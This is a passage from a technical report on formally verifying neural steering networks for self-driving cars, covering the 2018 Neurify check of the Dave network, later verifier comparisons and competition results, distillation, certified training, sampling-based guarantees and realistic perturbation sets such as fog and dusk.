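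The team avoided many calls to Marabou by using monotonicity. The set of all shifts up to 0.3 contains the set of all shifts up to 0.2, so if the larger set is safe, the smaller one is too, and any counterexample in the smaller set is also in the larger one. In the contrast checks, a binary search can therefore find the point where the verdict changes. The search took 3,915 calls, or between three and four per image instead of nine, and the other 62% of the verdicts followed from those results.

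For noise and brightness together, the search moves through the grid like a staircase. It starts with the most noise and the least brightness change:

- If the set is safe, every set with the same brightness and less noise is safe too. The search moves on to the next brightness level.
- If the set contains a counterexample, so does every set with the same noise and a larger brightness change. The search moves down to the next noise level.

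Each answer eliminates a row or a column, so a five-by-six grid needs at most ten calls. The study used 13,231 calls for the 1,097 images that finished, about 12 per image. The extra calls must come from timeouts, which eliminate nothing and force further searches. The search still avoided 59% of the calls, but the share of time saved may differ, since one timeout can take as long as many easy proofs.

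Monotonicity holds whenever one set contains the other and the network, frame and tolerance stay the same. It also applies to the tolerance, so a proof at 10 degrees also holds at 30 degrees for the same set. It doesn't apply to single images, so steering that stays within tolerance at a shift of exactly 50 units may still fail at 30. It also doesn't apply to sets that only look ordered, such as "10 to 20 units brighter" and "50 to 60 units brighter", because neither contains the other.

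### Running every image instead

Splitting may be unnecessary when brightness changes only in whole units. A change of up to 100 units in either direction gives only 201 images, and an engineer can run them all, as VeriVis did in 2017. On a laptop, a Dave network with the same input size as Neurify's took about 32 milliseconds per image, so 201 images would take between six and seven seconds, whereas Neurify's time limit for one property was an hour.

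By running every image, VeriVis found up to 65 times as many failing brightness values as a gradient-based search. On one image classifier, the failing values followed no obvious pattern, so testing only the brightest and darkest versions would not have been enough.

Although light changes continuously, a proof for the smooth line x₀ + b**1** doesn't strictly cover every image a camera can record as the scene brightens. A camera rounds each pixel value separately. While the scene brightens by one unit, each of Dave's 30,000 values can move up at a different moment, so the camera can record up to 30,000 different images between one whole-number shift and the next, or up to six million over the whole range. VeriVis doesn't test these images either. To cover them, the verified set must also allow each pixel value to differ from the line by up to one unit. Such a set combines brightness and noise,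 like those Elboher and colleagues checked.

A better argument against testing every image is that each added parameter multiplies the number of images. Combining every contrast factor with every brightness shift gives 33 million images per frame, which would take about 12 days to test at 32 milliseconds each. The time could be far shorter for a small network like Dave, which needs only about 1.1 million multiplications per image. A modern graphics processor can do trillions per second, so the whole job might take minutes. But adding haze in 256 steps would bring the total to more than eight billion images per frame, and each further change would multiply it again.

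A large number of combinations can also exaggerate the benefit of a proof. Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten fog strengths at each of 133 positions make 10 to the power of 133 combinations, far too many to drive. Their criterion is an average, however, so an engineer can find the worst of the ten strengths at each position separately, with 1,330 runs of the network on stored frames. The proof also covers the strengths between those ten, which is useful but a much smaller gain than a reader might expect from the number of combinations.

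When noise changes each pixel independently, even one unit of it produces far too many images to test one by one. Showing that no small pixel error can move the steering too far therefore requires a proof.

For a plain 8-bit brightness change on a network of Dave's size, a verifier is therefore not worth running. It is worth running when the set includes noise or rounding, when several changes combine, or when the claim must cover every value in a continuous range. Even then, an engineer should first test the network on a few hundred images from the set. Any failure disproves safety for that frame within seconds, so the verifier, which takes hours, only has to run on the frames that pass.

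## What the 2018 check of the Dave network found

Wang and colleagues checked the Dave network on ten random camera images. They tested four kinds of change on each image, each at five strengths, and gave Neurify one hour to check each of the resulting 200 properties. Each property required the steering angle to stay within 30 degrees of its original value. That figure probably refers to the steering wheel, in which case the limit at the road wheels is about 2 degrees.

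The network came from the Udacity recordings, with 101,396 images for training and 5,614 for testing. Neurify ran on a server with 8 processor cores and 256 GB of memory. These are the verdicts:

| Change | Strength | Safe (%) | Violated (%) | Timeout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| | 2 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| | 5 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| | 8 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
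| L1 noise | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | 300 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| | 500 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| | 700 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Brightness shift | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | 70 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| | 80 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| | 90 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| | 100 | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Contrast factor | 0.2 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| | 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | 1.01 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | 2.5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

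Each 10% represents one image. The noise and brightness strengths are on the 0–255 scale, and the L1 strength limits the sum of all the changes in an image. Brightness here means shifting all pixel values by the same amount, which is probably what the paper's ambiguous formula means. A contrast factor of 0.2 covers every factor from 0.2 to 1, and 2.5 covers every factor from 1 to 2.5.

### Totals that don't add up

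The paper's summary table gives different totals for Dave: 80 safe, 82 violated and 58 timed out, or 220 cases. Converting the percentages into images gives only 200:

| | Safe | Violated | Timeout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | 6 | 29 | 15 | 50 |
| L1 noise | 22 | 15 | 13 | 50 |
| Brightness shift | 17 | 21 | 12 | 50 |
| Contrast scaling | 21 | 14 | 15 | 50 |
| Sum | 66 | 79 | 55 | 200 |
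| Summary table | 80 | 82 | 58 | 220 |
| Difference | 14 | 3 | 3 | 20 |

L-infinity noise, brightness and contrast account for 150 of the 220 cases, and L1 noise accounts for another 50. The remaining 20 could be two more strengths with ten images each, which the researchers may have run but left out of the detailed results. The preprint and the conference version give the same totals, so the mismatch didn't arise in the final edit.

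The summary table contains at least one other error. For the convolutional digit classifier, it lists 91 properties as safe and 476 as violated, while the detailed results add up to 476 safe and 91 violated. The detailed figures are the plausible ones because the number of safe images falls from 100 at a noise level of 1 to none at 15, as it should when each level allows all the changes allowed at the previous one. The detailed results are also the better source for Dave.

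The mismatch barely affects the share of properties that Neurify decided, which is 72.5% of the 200 and 73.6% of the 220. Neither share is very informative about the network, because both depend on which strengths the researchers chose. Of the 66 proofs, 50 come from the five mildest settings, where every image passed. The other fifteen settings produced 16 proofs out of a possible 150.

### How to read the verdicts

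Under L-infinity noise, timeouts are most common at a strength of 2, between a level where half of the images are provably safe and one where most provably fail. They peak at 300 under L1 noise, at 70 for brightness changes, and at 0.5 for contrast changes that darken the image. Timeouts are common at these strengths because the true steering range ends close to the tolerance, so even a slightly loose bound leaves the result undecided. In a much larger set of allowed images, failures are common and the solver soon finds one.

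Neurify therefore decided five images at a noise level of 1, three at 2, seven at 5 and all ten at 8, either by proving them safe or by finding a counterexample. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues noticed a similar rise elsewhere in the results and called it counter-intuitive. The rise here is explained by the counterexamples, which account for all the decisions at 8 and 10. A higher noise level enlarges the set of images to check, which makes safety harder to prove but counterexamples easier to find.

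When the check times out on an image, the network may be either safe or unsafe on that image. At a brightness shift of 70, three of the ten images are safe, three fail and four are undecided, so the true number of safe images is between three and seven. The figures "30% safe" and "30% violated" are therefore both minimums, and reporting either one without the undecided images could mislead.

Neurify spent four hours on the four undecided images without reaching a verdict. Running the network on every whole-unit shift of those images would take about 18 seconds and could have settled some of them, because any failure would change an image's result from a timeout to a violation.

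The results for noise and brightness differ most at a strength of 10, where all ten images fail under noise but pass under a brightness shift. The altered images that cause the failures must therefore be ones in which pixels change by different amounts. Someone who saw only the noise results might wrongly conclude that Dave can't handle a slight change of light in these images.

The L1 results are harder to explain. Neurify found violations on four images at a limit of 300, which is barely enough to turn one of Dave's 30,000 input values from black to white. The brightness shift of 10 adds up to a change of 300,000, yet it passed on every image.

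If the steering angle responded roughly in proportion to each pixel value and depended equally on all of them, an L1 limit would have to be 30,000 times the L-infinity limit to have the same effect. Neurify found violations on half of the images at an L1 strength of 500, and it would have reached the same share at an L-infinity strength between 2 and 5. The ratio is therefore between 100 and 250, which would mean that less than 1% of the pixel values have nearly all the influence on the steering angle. This is possible, since lane markings cover only a small part of a frame, but the program may instead have checked a different L1 set from the one in the formula. Inspecting the counterexamples would show which explanation is right, because a true L1 counterexample should differ from the original image in only a few places.

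All 20 properties are safe at contrast factors of 0.99 and 1.01, but these factors cover changes of only 1%. At the next strengths tested, Neurify proved one image safe at 0.5 and none at 2.5. Doubling the light multiplies pixel values by about 1.37 and halving it multiplies them by about 0.73, so both changes fall between the tested factors. Only the image proved safe down to 0.5 has a proof that covers halved light, and no image has one that covers doubled light.

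The brightness results have a similar gap. The share of provably safe images drops from 100% at a shift of 10 to 30% at a shift of 70, with no results for shifts in between. A binary search on each image, like the one in the Airbus study, would have located the drop more precisely than the steps from 70 to 100.

Under a stricter tolerance, such as 10 degrees, all 79 violations would still be violations, but the 66 proofs might no longer hold. The published percentages don't show how close each image came to 30 degrees.

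### What ten images can show

Since each proof covers a single frame, an estimate of how the network would do on other frames is ordinary sampling. If a share p of all frames would pass, the probability that ten random frames all pass is p¹⁰. For p = 0.74,

$$0.74^{10}\approx 0.05 .$$

After ten passes out of ten, the true pass rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. If the ten images came from the 5,614 test images, about 1,450 of those could fail at a shift of only 10 units. To support a pass rate of at least 99% at the same confidence, an engineer would need to test 299 random frames with no failures.

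Timeouts add to the uncertainty. At a brightness shift of 70, between three and seven of the ten images would pass, depending on how the unfinished checks would have ended. The standard 95% interval starts at 7% for three out of ten and ends at 93% for seven out of ten, so the true pass rate could be anywhere in that range.

Ten images are enough to show the largest differences between types of image change. At a strength of 10, at least 74% of frames withstand the brightness shift and at most 26% withstand the noise, each at 95% confidence. But the sample is too small to rank Dave against a similar network that passed on eight images instead of ten.

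The researchers appear to have used the same ten images for all 200 verdicts, since the number of safe images never rises as a set grows. The verdicts are therefore not 200 independent pieces of evidence. Testing more strengths helps locate the limit for those images, but only more images would make the estimate for other frames more precise. The added images would need to come from different roads and times of day, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Even a large random sample from the Udacity recordings would describe only the conditions in those recordings.

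### What was new in 2018

The check was the first formal analysis of a driving network with more than 10,000 ReLUs. The word "formal" distinguishes it from work a year earlier, when Pei and colleagues ran VeriVis on four self-driving networks (Rambo and three open-source networks based on DAVE-2) and also called that verification. VeriVis ran every image in a set through the network, whereas Neurify could also prove properties for sets too large to list.

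*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* lists the network as a manually simplified version of a larger one, with half the layers of DAVE-2. A proof for the simplified network depends on its exact weights, so it doesn't carry over to the original, even if both steer equally well on average.

One reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues judged the improvement over earlier verifiers to be about tenfold, but doubted that this kind of check mattered much, saying it gives "absolute confidence about a tiny sliver of the possible attack space". The reviewer added that most networks don't satisfy even the properties that such tools can check.

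The noise results support the second point, since no image was provably safe at a strength of 5 or more. The first point matters more for noise than for brightness, because an attacker can choose a change outside the verified set, while the light on a road is not chosen to mislead the network. For changes of light, a small set is useful if it contains the images the camera will record, but the 2018 check did not test whether it does.

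### Other tools on the same problems

For some years no verifier except Neurify used the Dave benchmark. Shriver and colleagues, in their paper on DNNV, a tool that translates problems between verifiers, explain that the network was stored in a file format specific to Neurify. The properties were also written into Neurify's code, so changing one meant editing and recompiling the program. DNNV keeps the network in ONNX, a format that most machine-learning software can export, and the property in a short separate script.

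The DNNV study describes the benchmark as 200 properties, 50 for each kind of change. This matches the detailed results of 2018 but not the 220 cases in the summary. With DNNV, all of the 13 verifiers considered could run on the benchmark except Reluplex, which doesn't support convolutional layers, and MIPVerify, which doesn't accept input sets of this shape. The study only counts which tools accept a benchmark, and a tool that accepts a problem may still fail to solve it.

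The verdicts come from *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, another study by the same group. In it, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer tried four verifiers, five adversarial attacks and a program that tests random images on the 50 properties for L-infinity noise. Each run could again use eight processor cores for one hour.

The attacks needed some preparation, because they look for an image that changes a classifier's answer, and Dave outputs an angle. The researchers therefore added two small layers behind the network. For the upper steering limit, these layers compute

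$$r(x)=\max\bigl(0,\; f(x_0)+\tau-f(x)\bigr),$$

which is the room left before the angle reaches the limit. They compare r with a second output that is always 0. While r is larger, the extended network classifies the image as "no violation", and once r falls to 0 it classifies the image as "violation". An attack that tries to change the class now pushes the steering towards its limit. A second extended network does the same for the lower limit.

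These were the results on the 50 noise properties, next to those of 2018:

| Tool | Safe | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify, 2018 | 6 | 29 | 15 |
| Neurify, rerun | 0 | 33 | 17 |
| ERAN | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Planet | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| DeepFool (an attack) | cannot prove | 44 | 6 |

Reluplex, the fourth verifier, could not run. Planet, which relies on a solver, ran out of time on every property. ERAN finished within the hour but proved none of them. It computes bounds with zonotopes and doesn't search for counterexamples, so it could not have found a violation either.

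The rerun failed to reproduce the six proofs of 2018, so only the original run has produced them. Shriver and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the rerun had 64 GB of memory where the original server had 256 GB, and some of the original proofs may have taken most of the hour.

The DeepFool attack provides some indirect support for the six noise proofs from 2018. It found 44 violations, the same number as the 29 violations and 15 timeouts of 2018 combined. If both studies used the same images, as seems likely, the simplest explanation is that every noise timeout in 2018 was an undiscovered violation and that the six proofs were correct. Half of the images would then pass at a noise level of 1, one in ten at 2, and none at 5 or above. The published totals don't identify the individual images, so the match could still be a coincidence.

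Four of the five attacks found more violations than Neurify, and the median time to find a violation was about 20 seconds. The program that tests random images found none, probably because random changes to 30,000 values rarely push the steering consistently in one direction. When the same properties were tested on a larger Dave network with 82,669 neurons, Neurify ran out of memory before it found any violation. Across both networks, the attacks found 82 violations, including all 33 that Neurify found.

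In 2018, by contrast, Neurify had found more than twice as many violations as a gradient-based attack on small digit classifiers. That test used a different attack, but it also used smaller networks. On a small classifier, Neurify can split enough ReLUs within the hour to find failures that an attack misses, while on Dave it often runs out of time first. An engineer who ran DeepFool first on the 50 noise properties would have quickly settled 44 of them, leaving six for the verifier to try to prove.

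## How large a network can be checked

A network's size affects whether it can be checked, though no single number of parameters (weights and constants) marks the limit. The larger Dave network was too big for Neurify, but at an event in July 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties it tried on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. At the same event, most tools could prove or disprove few or none of the properties of a network with 275 parameters.

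### The 2026 competition

Both results come from the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, which runs all verifiers on the same problems and on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, using one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, and decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came a close second.

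These are α,β-CROWN's verdicts on some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Free numbers in the input | Average time limit | Safe | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
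| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | under 30 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |

VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, over 1,300 times as many as Dave. Its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole photograph, and changing one pixel leaves most of the early ReLUs unchanged. α,β-CROWN's perfect score on these properties therefore doesn't mean that it could handle strong noise over a full camera frame.

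The TinyImageNet result understates what the tool can do on ordinary images, because the proposers had removed most of the cases that plain CROWN could prove. They did the same for two classifiers of 32 × 32 images with 100 classes. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN decided 64.5% of 200 cases for these classifiers in 2025, again with 100 seconds per case.

There are no proofs for the traffic-sign networks, probably because the networks are not robust to the noise tested rather than because the verifier failed. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found violations in 43 of the 45 cases, which used noise of 1 to 15 units, so at most two of the properties could have been true.

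For the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties safe, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's score is somewhat suspect because the proposers had filtered out images for which an attack succeeded, so a tool that called everything safe would have received nearly full marks. ACT also returned ten incorrect or unsupported results elsewhere in the competition.

An engineer who downloads a verifier shouldn't expect to match these figures, since many teams tune their tools to each group of problems. Ladner and colleagues include a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without splitting a problem into smaller cases. It solved 46% of the problems in the main track. On TinyImageNet it found 35 violations but did not prove any property.

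Rounding can also affect a verdict very close to the limit. On 50 problems about an adaptive cruise controller, α,β-CROWN reported 34 safe and 16 violated, while Vibecheck found 17 violations, so at least one problem received both verdicts. The organisers penalised neither tool. Under their rules, a counterexample that misses the limit by up to 0.0001 earns full points but does not count as proof that another tool was wrong. This is easy to avoid for a steering network. Ghalan and colleagues allow a deviation of 0.0120 in the network's own units, so tightening the tolerance by 1%, or 0.00012, would leave enough room.

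### Why the ReLU count misleads

The verifier PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG16. On the network with 275 parameters, it proved none of the 68 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. PyRAT had much less time per problem on the small network, but the properties also differ. The small network models whether a controller keeps a drone stable, and each of its properties covers a whole region of the drone's possible states, while a property of VGG16 covers only images close to one photograph.

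α,β-CROWN decided 99 of 100 cases for the indoor object classifiers, but those cases covered only camera movements of about 0.01 mm or turns of a tiny fraction of a degree. A car at 20 miles per hour travels 0.01 mm in about a millionth of a second.

The number of free inputs matters as much as the width of the set. The competition's most similar network to a steering network is an aircraft taxiing controller. Its proposers placed an image generator in front of the controller, so the combined network has only four free inputs, which are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. Nine tools decided all 60 cases. In 2025 three tools also decided every case for a group of image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters and five free inputs. A brightness shift on a steering network has the same advantage, because a single number controls every pixel.

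Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in difficulty. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is stable and outputs z. One could replace it with

$$2+\max(0,z-2)-\max(0,2-z),$$

which also equals z but contains two unstable ReLUs. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter uses rewritten networks of this general kind, which behave as before but have fewer stable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN decided all 120 of its cases, while SuperSimple managed 52.

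Ghalan and colleagues found the ReLU count misleading for steering networks too. On their arterial road, the certified steering ranges in fog were wider for smaller networks. A smaller network takes less computation to bound, but it may react more strongly to fog, and no verifier can certify a range narrower than the network's actual response.

### The tools on driving networks

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes how a group at Maynooth University tried several verifiers on its own network, which guides a small robot car along a track of Lego road plates. The network takes a 112 × 112 greyscale image and outputs the x and y coordinates of the centre of the path, from which the software computes the motor commands. It was trained on 385 images.

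The network has about 234,000 parameters, nearly as many as the 252,000 or so in NVIDIA's steering design, but it has only 16,064 ReLUs, compared with NVIDIA's 107,032. By ReLU count, it is about 1.6 times the size of Dave and should have been small enough to check.

Bukhari and colleagues wanted to prove that a small amount of L-infinity noise could not move the predicted point too far. They found α,β-CROWN unsuitable for a regression task without modification. They then tried four other tools through DNNV. ERAN returned "unknown" after five seconds, Reluplex and BaB did not support the network's operations, and nnenum stopped with a generic error.

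NNV did return bounds. These are the ranges for one image and the ordinarily trained network, in pixels:

| Noise on the normalised image | Range of x | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 to 107 | 19 to 97 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

If the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1, the weaker noise is a quarter of one step on a 255-step brightness scale. Even so, the computed range for x covers almost the full width of the image. At the stronger noise level, the bounds are so wide that the point could be anywhere in the image.

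A wide computed range may just be a loose one, so it doesn't establish that the network is sensitive to small changes, as Bukhari and colleagues suggest. Their second network points to looseness. They trained it with an added penalty for breaking the noise property, and it satisfied the property far more often under attack than the first network did, yet its computed ranges were slightly wider.

Some of the trouble was avoidable. The Maynooth network ends in a tanh function, which many tools don't support. Because tanh always increases, an engineer can delete that layer and convert the limits on its output into equivalent limits on its input. Regression itself doesn't prevent checking. In 2025, six tools, including α,β-CROWN and NNV, proved or disproved all 62 properties of three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component.

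The two max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, are a bigger problem. A verifier for ReLU networks can handle them through the identity

$$\max(a,b)=b+\max(0,a-b),$$

but each block then needs three extra ReLUs, or 11,760 in all. Dave, NVIDIA's design and the 2026 students shrink the image with strides instead, which adds no new kind of operation.

In 2022, researchers searched for violations in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but did not attempt proofs. A search only has to run the network, and perhaps compute its gradients, so it still works on networks too large for bounds to be useful.

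### Distilling a smaller network

Instead of waiting for a better verifier, an engineer can change the network. In distillation, a large network (the teacher) supplies the target outputs for training a smaller one (the student). Ghalan and colleagues used a teacher of NVIDIA's type with about 107,000 ReLUs and never tried to verify it. Their four students have these sizes:

| Road | Training conditions | ReLUs | Share of the teacher's count |
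|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear only | 5,152 | 5% |
| Highway | clear, fog, night and low sun | 15,456 | 14% |
| Arterial | clear only | 50,944 | 48% |
| Arterial | clear, fog, night and low sun | 101,888 | 95% |

The largest student has almost as many ReLUs as its teacher, but in four layers instead of eight. Greater depth loosens the bounds, so a wide, shallow student can be useful even if it is barely smaller than its teacher.

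Small networks are also harder to train well. Ghalan and colleagues let first the teacher and then the student drive. Whenever the network left the lane, they added the correct steering for those positions to the training data and trained it again. Refining the teacher further, even after it drove within the limit, improved the student by a factor of 2.7. They also cropped the image tightly around the road, which keeps lane markings legible at low resolution but hides everything outside the crop from the network.

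When a student network needs more capacity, the researchers advise widening it rather than enlarging its input image, because a larger image enlarges the set to be bounded. This is good advice for pixel noise, where each added pixel value is another free variable. It is less convincing for their blends of clear and degraded frames, which have one free variable at any resolution. In any case, the arterial students needed a larger input before they could drive acceptably.

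*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* automates much of this work. An engineer specifies which layers to remove or shrink, and the software builds the smaller network and distils the original into it. The smaller network is meant to have similar accuracy, but it is not guaranteed to compute the same function.

A proof about a student therefore says nothing about its teacher. Call the student S and the teacher T. For any altered image x,

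$$|T(x)-T(x_0)|\le |T(x)-S(x)|+|S(x)-S(x_0)|+|S(x_0)-T(x_0)| .$$

The proof bounds the middle term, and running each network once on the original frame gives the last. The first term is the gap between the two networks, which must be bounded for every image in the set. That requires a proof involving the teacher, which the engineer hoped to avoid. A small average gap on test frames is not enough, because the worst image may not be among them. The only safe option is to have the student steer the car, as Ghalan and colleagues did in their simulator.

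The same caution applies when engineers round a network's weights to 8 bits to run it on a cheaper chip. Tumlin and colleagues describe ModelStar, a method that bounds a network's output when its weights may vary slightly. With changes the size of 8-bit rounding in one layer of a digit classifier, ModelStar proved 69 of 100 images safe, compared with 13 for an earlier method, but real rounding affects every layer. An engineer who already has the rounded weights can give them to the verifier directly, though ModelStar and most other tools don't account for rounding in the chip's arithmetic.

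### Training for tight bounds

In certified training, the program computes a range for the network's output over the perturbation set for each training image, usually with plain intervals because they take little compute. It then penalises the worst output in that range, which gradually moves the weights towards values that give a narrow range. On a steering network, the penalty would apply to the ends of the computed steering range.

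The penalty added at Maynooth instead used single images found by an attack, so it improved the network's behaviour on such images but did not penalise loose bounds.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six classifiers trained with bounds. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Images and noise | Network | Correct on clean images | Correct and proved safe | Undecided |
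|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

(CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes.)

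Training the standard network for noise of 8 units instead of 2 lowers its accuracy from 83.5% to 57.2%, but α,β-CROWN can then give a definite result in nearly every case.

Widening a steering network can make it harder to verify. Of the two networks trained for 2 units, the wide one is more accurate, and it would also be more robust if all its undecided cases turned out safe. But α,β-CROWN leaves twice as many cases undecided for the wide network as for the narrower one, so the engineer gets fewer proofs. Widening is still preferable to deepening.

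All of these results concern noise. A steering network that only has to withstand a brightness shift probably needs less help from training, because splitting the brightness range into short intervals already gives tight bounds. Sacrificing a quarter of the network's accuracy for such a property would not be worthwhile.

### Current driving models

Alpamayo 1, a driving model that NVIDIA released for research in January 2026, has 10 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as VGG16 and 40,000 times as many as NVIDIA's 2016 steering design. It takes video and produces a planned path and a written explanation, so the safety property would also need to be rewritten before anyone could check it.

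Models of this kind are also harder to check because they use transformers, which multiply values that all depend on the image. A ReLU can be bounded with two straight lines, but products of two uncertain values and the exponential functions in transformers are curved, and their bounds get loose quickly. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 cases undecided with noise of one unit.

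The steering networks that verifiers can handle are much closer to the research designs of 2016 than to the driving models of 2026. A proof about a small network could still be useful if that network has a separate function in the vehicle, such as a simple backup that keeps the car in its lane. The proof would not apply to a large model driving the same road.

### Guarantees from random samples

For networks beyond the reach of bounds, NNV offers a statistical method based on conformal inference. In its simplest form, an engineer draws n random images from the perturbation set, runs the network on each, and records the largest change in steering. Every image, including one more random draw, has the same chance of producing the largest change. The next image therefore exceeds the recorded maximum with a probability of at most

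$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 999 sample images, conformal inference can bound the chance that a new output falls outside the predicted range at one in a thousand. The method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works with any architecture, and its computing time grows only with the time it takes to run the network. Tumlin and colleagues use it for networks that outline regions in lung X-rays and are too large for exact methods.

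A conformal check's guarantee covers a random image from the set, not the worst one. In tests by Shriver and colleagues, random images revealed none of the 44 violations among Dave's 50 noise properties, so a conformal check would very likely have approved the steering in all 50 cases. Those approvals would have been correct for random noise, but not for the worst-case noise that poses the danger.

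One in a thousand is also a high failure rate for a car. A network that issues five commands a second issues 18,000 an hour, and if the frames were independent, 18 of those commands could exceed the limit. Neighbouring frames aren't independent, so the failures might come in one long run, which would be worse.

In the 2025 competition, NNV reported that 190 of the 200 cases for the 100-class image networks were safe, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200. At least 19 of NNV's safe verdicts must therefore be false, and one of the two scoring rules that Kaulen and colleagues applied counted exactly 19 as wrong. They don't record which of NNV's methods produced the verdicts. It was probably the conformal one, because a sound method should not return false proofs and the best sound verifier proved only 100 cases.

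SobolBox, another tool in that competition, infers safety from samples that it improves with a local search. It reported 795 of 1,080 properties as safe for two small text classifiers with only 30 inputs each. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 and found 433 safe, so at least 362 of SobolBox's safe results were wrong.

Sampling loses much less when the only change is a plain brightness shift. With 999 random shifts between −100 and 100 units, the average gap between neighbouring shifts is 0.2 units, and sampling would miss a failure only if it fit inside a gap. Evenly spaced shifts would work slightly better and need no statistics. With either method, a result based on samples belongs in a separate column from "safe", along with the number of images and how they were chosen.

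## Checking that the set matches what a car meets

A proof about a brightness shift covers only the images that its formula produces, and a camera at dusk doesn't record those images. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the car's headlights come on once the sun is below the horizon. Ghalan and colleagues found that the headlights brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker. A brightness shift can't produce such a frame because it either brightens every pixel or darkens every pixel. Contrast scaling and gamma can't either. All three formulas compute a pixel's new value from its old value alone, so two pixels that are equally grey by day remain equal, though at night one may be in the headlight beam and the other on the dark verge.

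Most images in a noise box large enough to contain the night frame are speckled ones that no camera could form, so a counterexample from it is not evidence of how the network would steer at night. If a patch of road darkens from 0.6 by day to 0.1 at night, ε must be at least 0.5, or about 128 units on the 0–255 scale. The Dave network failed on all ten frames at 8 units. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, describe the same problem with movement, where a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel and a noise limit wide enough to allow for that is too loose to be useful.

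*Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that evaluates driving networks under image changes too small to see and gives probabilistic guarantees on their behaviour. Such guarantees usually concern a random image, not the worst one. Dusk and fog are easy to see, and Ghalan and colleagues note that this work leaves large physical changes, such as an overall drop in light, as an open problem. A probabilistic guarantee for dusk would also require data on how often a car meets each level of light.

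### Two renders from one camera position

Ghalan and colleagues avoid such formulas by blending two rendered frames from the same camera position, one clear and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The strength s runs from 0 for the clear frame to 1 for the full condition.

A real car can't supply such pairs, because it can't photograph the same spot twice from exactly the same position with only the weather changed. The researchers tried ACDC, a public photo collection that pairs each bad-weather frame with a clear view of the same place. Its pairs come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and parts of the scene also differ, and a blend would mix in those differences. The researchers also gave up on rain, because CARLA's rain varies randomly over time, which a blend of two fixed frames can't represent.

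Getting frames to match takes some care even in a simulator, so the team fixed the time step, made each steering command take effect at its intended moment, and turned off background loading of texture detail. They also checked at every position that the stored frame was the one the network had received while driving.

The abandoned fog formula was the Koschmieder model, which fades each object towards the colour of the fog according to its distance. On the road area of the image, it reproduced CARLA's fog with an R² of 0.848, meaning it accounted for about 85% of the variation in pixel values. But the network reacted much more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so bounds from the formula would have described the wrong disturbance. Formulas for night failed in the same way. R² gives every pixel in the area equal weight, while a steering network may depend mostly on a few, such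 as those along the lane markings. Errors in the remaining 15% can therefore affect the steering more than the 85% that fits.

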